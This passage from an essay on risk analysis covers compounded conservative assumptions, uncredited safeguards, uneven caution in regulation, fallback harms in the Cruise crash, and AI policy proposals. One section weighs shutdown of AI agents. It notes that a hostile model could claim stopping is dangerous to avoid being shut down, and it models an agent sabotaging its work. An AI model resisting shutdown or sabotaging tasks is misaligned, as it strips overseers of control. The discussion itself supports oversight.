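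At lower confidence, both figures may be too pessimistic. They are calculated as if every component were necessary, although the company might still shut down in time if it missed one deadline and beat another. A team that records a doubt also gets a lower figure than a team that never noticed it. Barrett and colleagues mention manual adjustments as a remedy but warn that these are subjective. A better remedy is to calculate the probability that matters for the claim, which here is the chance that the total time exceeds seven days. That chance depends on how the three delays vary together.

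### Multiplying cautious estimates

Risk calculations often multiply several uncertain factors, such as the number of attempts at misuse, the share that succeed and the harm from each success. A cautious analyst may set each factor at its 95th percentile, the value it has only a 5% chance of exceeding, and describe the product as a 95th percentile too. If the factors are independent, the product is usually at a much higher percentile.

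Suppose each factor is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal distribution, and that the logarithms all have the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The 95th percentile of each logarithm is $1.645\sigma$ above its average. Adding $n$ of them gives a total $1.645\,n\sigma$ above average, but the standard deviation of the sum is only $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. The product of the 95th percentiles is therefore at percentile

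$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645\,n\sigma}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(1.645\sqrt{n}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given number of standard deviations. For three factors, that is about the 99.8th percentile.

Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, measures the effect by this percentile and by the ratio of the calculated risk to the risk at the intended percentile. The ratio depends on how uncertain the factors are. The last column assumes that each factor's 95th percentile is ten times its median:

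| Number of factors | Percentile of the product | Calculated risk divided by the true 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 1 |
| 2 | 99.0 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 99.8 | 19 |
| 5 | 99.99 | 580 |

Cullen found that combining conservative assumptions had a dramatic effect in some cases and a slight one in others. According to *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen 1994), the size of the effect depends on the number of factors, their relative uncertainties and the chosen percentile. If one of three factors has a $\sigma$ ten times as large as each of the other two, the product of their 95th percentiles is only at about the 97.5th percentile of the overall distribution, because that one factor accounts for nearly all the uncertainty.

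Combining conservative assumptions can override a regulator's decision about how cautious to be. The US Environmental Protection Agency had decided that no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed to a cleaned-up waste site should face a cancer risk above its goal. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, argued that the agency's guidance combined so many cautious assumptions that it required far more protection than this. The calculated risks could still be valid upper limits, but they led to a stricter clean-up than the agency's stated policy called for.

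The Safety Directors Forum makes the same complaint about nuclear safety cases, where three inputs that are each ten times too high give a dose 1,000 times too high. It recommends using conservative values, such as 95th percentiles, for some inputs (typically two) and averages for the rest. This shortcut is reasonable but doesn't guarantee a 95th-percentile result. With ten independent lognormal factors whose 95th percentiles are each about 1.6 times their medians, the rule gives roughly the 92nd percentile. An analyst who has distributions for all the factors can simulate their product and read off the required percentile.

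The simulation has to include any dependence between the factors. If all three factors always rise and fall together, multiplying their 95th percentiles gives the 95th percentile of the product, with no extra margin. If the dependence is unknown, the calculated value is only guaranteed to be at or above the 85th percentile. This is because the product can exceed that value only if at least one factor exceeds its own 95th percentile, and the chance of that is at most 15%. A claim that the calculated value must be over-cautious therefore needs evidence about how the factors are related.

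Extra margin in the known factors also doesn't make up for a risk the analyst left out. In *Understanding Relative Risk*, El-Shanawany (2014) points to three severe accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, more than risk models had predicted despite their cautious inputs. He accepts that reactors differ too much for a simple comparison, but suspects that the cautious inputs made it easier to overlook what was missing from the models.

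A team can also rely on the same margin more than once. The Safety Directors Forum warns that safety cases sometimes cite one conservative assumption in response to several unexpected findings. Suppose the original calculation overstated a risk by a factor of ten, and three later findings each reveal a problem that triples the true risk. The margin covers any two of these problems, which multiply the risk by nine, but not all three, which multiply it by 27. Keeping a running total of how much of the margin each finding uses up would prevent this mistake.

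### One assumption, two claims

El-Shanawany's main example shows that a cautious figure can be right for one claim but not for another. A plant has two independent barriers, and an accident happens only if both fail. The analyst assumes that each fails 1 time in 100, though the best estimate is 1 in 1,000. Operators then take one barrier out of service for maintenance.

| | Cautious figure | Best estimate |
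|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure with both barriers | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance of failure with one barrier | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Increase during maintenance | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Share of yearly risk from 12 hours of maintenance | 12% | 58% |

If the best estimates are right, the cautious figures are upper limits on the chance of failure in both states. But they understate how much the risk rises when one barrier is missing, because they underestimate how useful that barrier is. A manager who saw only the cautious column might decide that shortening the maintenance wasn't worth the effort, even though those 12 hours account for more than half of the yearly risk.

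A company that switches off an AI monitor during an update is in the same position. Assuming that the monitor misses many attacks is conservative for a claim about the risk while the monitor is running, but not for a claim about how much risk the update adds. The conservative assumption for that second claim is that the monitor misses very few attacks.

### Checking a combination

An analyst can check a set of assumptions as follows:

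1. **Name the claim that each assumption serves.** Write down the exact quantity, such as the chance that all the filters fail or the increase in risk during an update. If one assumption serves two claims, check its direction for each.
2. **Look for shared causes.** Record which assumptions depend on the same data, people, model or written policy. Include other safety cases for the same system. Barrett and colleagues' checklist asks whether the assumptions in separate safety cases are compatible, and they may not be if one relies on staff checking every answer and another on staff rarely intervening.
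3. **Vary the assumptions jointly.** Ten assumptions with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, which a computer can usually try. If each combination needs an experiment, start with assumptions that share a cause and with safeguards that back each other up. Where an input could be most harmful in the middle of its range, include values between the ends.
4. **Check that the worst combination is possible.** As with rectangular uncertainty sets, impossible combinations can make a valid bound too loose. Exclude a combination only if there is evidence against it.
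5. **Calculate the result under different kinds of dependence.** Start with the limits that hold for any dependence. If the claim survives those, it needs no evidence about how the failures are related. If it doesn't, state how much overlap it can tolerate and test for that.
6. **Work out in advance what each test result would mean.** Put the doubts about the tests into the same model as the doubts about the system, and calculate confidence after a clean run as well as after a failure. As in conservative Bayesian inference, search again for the worst case once the results are in.

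In the hospital example, the joint search finds the 4% case, in which the AI makes more errors and staff still follow its advice. Step 4 is to check whether this could happen. If staff always stopped trusting an adviser that made many mistakes, it could not, and 3% would be the correct bound. The hospital would need to show that staff notice the mistakes in time, for instance by planting errors in the advice given in a simulated ward and counting how many the staff follow.

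If clean tests would lower confidence in the claim, the analyst should investigate the rival explanation for the clean results before running more tests. In Littlewood and Wright's first example, the analyst would check whether the oracle, which judges whether each test passed, catches known failures. If it did, that would remove much of the doubt that 17,921 clean tests had created.

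## Turning a risk bound into a decision

A company can have a correct upper bound on the risk of every option and still choose badly. Suppose it could deploy an AI system in two ways. Option A has a true risk of 1% and a bound of 10%, while option B has a true risk of 3% and a bound of 5%. If the company chooses the option with the lower bound, it accepts three times the risk of option A.

An upper bound on risk depends on both the size of the risk and how much the analyst doesn't know. Option A's bound is ten times its true risk and option B's is about 1.7 times, so A's bound is about six times as loose. B's true risk is only three times A's, so B has the lower bound even though it is the riskier option. Choosing the lower bound leads to this mistake whenever the safer option's bound is looser by a factor greater than the ratio of the true risks. Bounds alone settle a comparison only if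 one option's upper bound is below the other's lower bound.

### Safeguards that get no credit

Analysts often leave a safeguard out of a calculation because they can't prove how well it works. This overstates the total risk, which is conservative, but it also makes removing the safeguard appear to have no effect on risk.

A hypothetical reactor has a fault once in 10,000 years of operation. The fault will damage the core unless a backup pump works, and the pump fails one time in ten.

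| Chance of core damage per year | With the pump | Without the pump | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9 in 100,000 |
| Calculated with no credit for the pump | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | None |

Every risk in the bottom row is a true bound, but the increase is badly wrong. This is an extreme version of the earlier examples, where operators took a barrier out of service or a company switched off an AI monitor.

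The error could change a regulator's decision. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) gives guidelines for proposed changes to a nuclear plant. If a change raises the yearly chance of core damage by less than 1 in a million, the NRC will normally consider it without a calculation of the plant's total chance of core damage. If the increase is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the operator must show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 a year. The NRC wouldn't normally consider a larger increase. An operator who gave the pump no credit could therefore put its removal in the most lenient category, even though the actual increase is nine times the 1 in 100,000 limit.

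The NRC asks for a risk model that realistically reflects the plant as built and operated, and it compares the mean values of the results with its guidelines. It accepts a simple bounding analysis when the result is very small compared with the guideline. Operators who use mean values must still study uncertainty, including whether other reasonable assumptions would change the outcome.

An exaggerated risk can also mask another one. Suppose fires contribute 2 units of risk and pump failures contribute 1, so pump failures are a third of the total. If a cautious analyst puts fires at 20, pump failures fall to about 5% of the total, and a plant that gives extra maintenance to anything above 10% will leave the pumps out. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, describe how some estimates become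 more pessimistic than others in probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), which calculate the chances of different accidents. Fire analysts don't always account for every system that could limit an accident, because they would have to trace more cables. Their fire estimates can therefore be much more pessimistic than estimates for faults inside the plant's systems.

Drouin and colleagues say that the main use of a conservative analysis is to show that a risk is too small to affect the decision. They advise operators to report the result for each type of hazard alongside the total, so that the decision-maker can see where the estimates are conservative. If a conservative estimate exceeds the limit, the operator can replace it with a more realistic one.

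The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) allows accident simulations to use either conservative calculations or realistic ones with an allowance for uncertainty, but warns that conservative assumptions can produce the wrong sequence of events or unrealistic timings. The simulation might then give a safe upper limit on the peak temperature, but a plan for what operators should do at each stage would be based on an accident that couldn't happen that way.

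### Uneven caution and misdirected protection

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, argued that US agencies were making this kind of mistake across whole areas of regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated cancer risks by making a cautious assumption at almost every step. Senior officials there usually saw only the resulting upper limit, without a most likely figure or a range.

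Officials can rank risks wrongly when analysts exaggerate some more than others. If every estimate were ten times too high, the ranking would still be correct. But suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, and analysts overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then looks 2.5 times as dangerous as A, and officials will control the wrong substance more strictly. If the two are competing pesticides, banning B also leads farmers to use more of A.

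Following the same rules for every substance doesn't prevent this. The EPA used results from the most sensitive species tested, so a substance tested on more species was likely to get a higher risk estimate. The same can happen with AI models if a developer reports the highest danger score from any test team. Suppose two models are equally dangerous, and each team's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. If two teams test the first model and twenty test the second, the highest score will average about 2.8 points above the true level for the first and about 9.3 for the second, so the second will look about 6.5 points more dangerous on average.

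Caution also inflates risk estimates most where uncertainty is greatest. When Nichols and Zeckhauser were writing, a factor-of-two disagreement among experts about how many lives air bags would save was considered very large, while estimates for substances that might cause cancer routinely differed by a factor of 100 or more. In one study of a dry-cleaning fluid, analysts considered just two values for each of three factors and got risks that varied by a factor of 35,000. An agency that always uses the top of the range will tend to spend too much on the risks it understands least.

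The clearest example in the article is the EPA's 1985 decision to cut the amount of lead in petrol. Critics warned that refiners would replace the lead with benzene, which causes cancer. The benzene estimate was extrapolated from workers who had breathed several hundred parts per million to people breathing a few parts per billion in ordinary air. The lead estimate counted only effects at or near existing levels of exposure, and its figure for heart disease covered only white men aged 40 to 59. Comparing the two estimates directly therefore overstated the risk of benzene relative to lead.

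The episode is good evidence of uneven methods, but the agency still made the right choice. Even the cautious benzene estimate came to fewer than four cancers a year from petrol stations, while cutting lead might prevent 5,000 deaths a year from heart disease. Further analysis suggested that cutting lead would also reduce benzene overall, because leaded petrol was damaging the catalytic converters that clean exhaust fumes.

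Nichols and Zeckhauser propose comparing risks by their expected values, which are averages weighted by probability. Suppose chemical A gives each person exposed a 1 in 10,000 chance of cancer per year. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. B has the worse upper limit, but its expected risk is 1 in 20,000, so someone who chooses A to be safe doubles their expected risk.

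A government might still prefer A. If 100,000 people are exposed, A causes about 10 cancers a year, while B has a 5% chance of causing 100. Some people think deaths in a single disaster are worse than the same number of separate deaths, and one proposal makes the loss rise with the square of the number killed. If all these cancers were fatal, the loss would be 100 for A and an average of 500 for B. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubt that disasters deserve this extra weight, but they argue that a society that wants to apply it should do so when it compares the options, without changing the 5% probability. The same applies to catastrophic risks from AI, where people may reasonably disagree about the weight.

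### Finkel's reply

In *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, Finkel agreed that uneven caution distorts comparisons. His example is the common assumption that somebody lives right at the edge of a chemical plant and is always downwind. That is nearly true of some plants and far from true of others, so the resulting estimates aren't comparable. But he gave several reasons for thinking critics were wrong to conclude that the estimates were far too high overall. The piece is a short version of his 1989 article *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?*

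Cautious assumptions may offset factors that analysts leave out. Risk assessments often ignored the chemical vapors people inhale from hot tap water, and assumed that everyone was equally susceptible to cancer. Finkel also cited checks against real outcomes. One group found that, for about two dozen substances with reasonable data on both animals and people, cautious extrapolation from animals agreed fairly well, on average, with the cancers observed in people. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because there were few substances and the human data came mostly from small groups of relatively healthy workers.

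Another reason is that many uncertain risks have a long upper tail, so a few very high values pull up the average. In a sample of 5,000 homes in Pennsylvania, the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 picocuries per litre, and only about 20% of homes exceeded it. An 80th-percentile estimate, which sounds cautious, would therefore have been about the same as the expected value.

The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* takes this further. It comes from a member of a committee on which Finkel sat, so it is not an independent view, but anyone can check the mathematics. If a risk is lognormal and its logarithm has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then

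$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{\sigma^2/2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\text{95th percentile}}{\text{median}} = e^{1.645\,\sigma}.$$

With a standard error of a factor of 10 in either direction, the mean is about 14 times the median and the 90th percentile is about 19 times the median. Once the factor exceeds about 27, the mean is higher than the 95th percentile, so an analyst who uses the 95th percentile as a cautious value will understate the expected risk. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk can easily be that uncertain, so a high percentile isn't necessarily cautious.

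Finkel's points are a good answer to the charge that all the estimates were greatly exaggerated, but they don't solve the ranking problem, because the omissions and long tails also vary between risks. Finkel notes that best estimates can misrank risks too. He would replace single figures with every plausible value and its probability, though he admits that this is expensive, hard to explain and open to manipulation. Nichols and Zeckhauser also want ranges with probabilities, so the two sides agree more on what analysts should report than on how inaccurate the existing figures were.

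They differ more on whether caution belongs in the estimate itself. The National Academies paper compares a cautious regulator to a traveller who allows extra time to catch a plane because arriving late is worse than arriving early. If each minute late is nine times as bad as each minute early, the traveller should allow enough time for 90% of possible journeys. This is a good reason to choose a high percentile when deciding how much protection to provide. It doesn't justify comparing two routes by their slowest plausible times, since the route with the worse delays may still be better on average. The paper accepts central estimates for ranking, and conservative ones for screening out risks too small to need further study.

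### Fallback actions

Any comparison has to include what happens if the system doesn't act. Waiting can be worse than acting, as in the example of an agent that valued waiting at zero. A robot that freezes in a crowd can become an obstacle. A fallback can also do direct harm, as an accident in San Francisco showed.

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked hard but hit her and stopped. According to Cruise's recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that November, the software then classified the crash as a side collision. It was designed to pull over after that kind of crash so that the car wouldn't block traffic and cause another accident. The woman was under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it pulled over. California's Department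 of Motor Vehicles put its speed at about 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over is often sensible after a collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. It was dangerous here because the software had estimated the woman's position incorrectly, and the fallback relied on that estimate. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

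Let $q$ be the chance that someone is under the car, $H$ the harm from moving if someone is there, and $S$ the harm from staying put if nobody is. If the other two outcomes do no harm, moving is better only when

$$(1-q)\,S > q\,H, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q < \frac{S}{S+H}.$$

If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as the average result of blocking the lane, the car should move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below about 0.1%. After hitting a pedestrian, a car would need very good evidence to be that sure.

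Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay still after a similar crash. It estimated that, without the change, a crash of this type with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That rarity helps explain why ordinary driving might not reveal the fault. Staying still can also be dangerous, for instance on a railway crossing, so developers have to test this fallback too.

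### Stopping an AI agent in the middle of a task

People often treat shutdown as the safe option for an AI agent. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, in THE Journal, reported that under the draft, models must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training but planned to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

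The case for accepting shutdown without exceptions holds even if stopping sometimes causes harm. If a model may refuse to stop when it judges that stopping would be dangerous, the exception relies on the model's judgement, and people are most likely to want to stop a model when they doubt that judgement. A model with hostile aims could also claim that stopping was dangerous whenever that suited it. It may be worth accepting an occasional harmful shutdown to be sure that the control works.

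Even so, stopping an agent can do serious harm. If an agent is moving patient records between two hospital databases and deletes each old record before checking the new copy, stopping it halfway may leave doctors without information they need. Stopping an agent that has switched off a security system to update it could leave that system off.

These points support different conclusions, the first about who decides whether the agent stops and the second about how much damage stopping does. A developer can require the agent to obey every authorised shutdown and also design the task so that stopping does little damage. In the hospital, the agent could keep every old record until it had checked the whole transfer. It could also keep a log of unfinished steps, so a person could complete or reverse them without its help.

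The developer can measure the remaining risk by stopping a test copy of the agent at random moments and recording the damage. If 200 independent stops cause no serious damage, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of random stops would cause it. The test should also include stops at the worst moments, such as just after a deletion, because an operator may have to intervene then.

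Someone who can stop an agent still has to decide when to do so. Suppose stopping now would do 5 units of harm. Waiting ten minutes for a safe stopping point would do 100 if the agent is sabotaging the work and none otherwise. If the chance of sabotage is 1%, waiting is better because its expected harm is only 1. If the chance is 20%, the expected harm of waiting rises to 20, and the operator should stop the agent immediately. The same comparison applies to an agent that stops on its own whenever it is unsure, since nobody has ordered it to stop.

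### Limits that move the risk elsewhere

A precaution can reduce the risk it targets and increase another. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

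Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$th word or part of a word before seeing it, then over $N$ of them

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\Big).$$

A model that always gives the correct next word a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, and better predictors have lower perplexity. A limit on ability would therefore set a minimum perplexity.

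A measure like this would be useful because companies could calculate it on the same texts without first agreeing on which tasks are dangerous. They could also track it while a model is still learning to predict text, long before anyone gives the model tools. A limit that applied to every company would reduce the pressure on each to keep up with the others.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text, but also risks over-optimisation.

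Whether such a limit would raise the total risk depends on how companies respond. Suppose a company gets 80 points of ability from learning to predict text and 20 from reinforcement learning. Suppose also that each point of the first kind adds 1 unit of risk and each point of the second adds 3. The total risk is 140. A limit then cuts the first kind to 60 points, and the company makes up a share $s$ of the lost 20 points by reinforcement learning. The new total is

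$$60 + 3\,(20 + 20s) = 120 + 60s.$$

The risk falls to 120 if the company makes up none of the loss and rises to 180 if it makes up all of it, although the model is then no more capable than before. The limit lowers the risk only if the company makes up less than a third of the loss. If both kinds of training were equally risky per point, the limit could not raise the total risk in this example.

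Kaplan's objection is therefore plausible, but how strong it is depends on how much ability companies would replace and how much riskier the replacement would be, both of which are unknown. The objection is to using perplexity alone, and it leaves open whether companies should agree on limits. They could combine perplexity with tests of what models can do after all their training, which would make it harder to shift ability from one kind of training to another, but the results of those tests are only lower bounds on capability.

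### Making the comparison

A decision-maker can combine bounds and best estimates as follows:

1. **List every option, including the fallback.** Describe what happens after the system stops, refuses or hands over to a person. Count the harm from each option over the same period and to everyone affected, including harm that moves to another system or company.
2. **Estimate the expected risk of each option and give a range.** Use an average over all the plausible values. The most likely value can be far below it when the risk has a long upper tail.
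3. **Compare the options under the same assumptions.** Suppose a company may face anywhere from 10 to 1,000 attacks a year, and one design lets through 1% of them while another lets through 3%. The ranges are 0.1 to 10 successful attacks and 0.3 to 30. They overlap almost completely, but the first design is better whatever the number of attacks.
4. **Use bounds to check each option against a fixed limit.** Find out which kind of figure the limit was written for. The NRC set its guidelines for mean values, so holding an upper bound to them is stricter than the NRC intended.
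5. **Choose among the options that pass by their expected harm.** If catastrophes or harm to bystanders should count for more, state the extra weight and check whether the choice depends on it.

Suppose the company with options A and B now has best estimates of 1% and 3%, along with the original bounds of 10% and 5%. If it must show that the risk is below 12%, both options pass and it should choose A. If it must show that the risk is below 6%, only B passes, even though A is probably safer. The company may then have to use B for now, but it has a strong reason to collect more evidence about A. Lowering A's bound from 10% to below 6% would let it switch to the option with a third of the expected risk.
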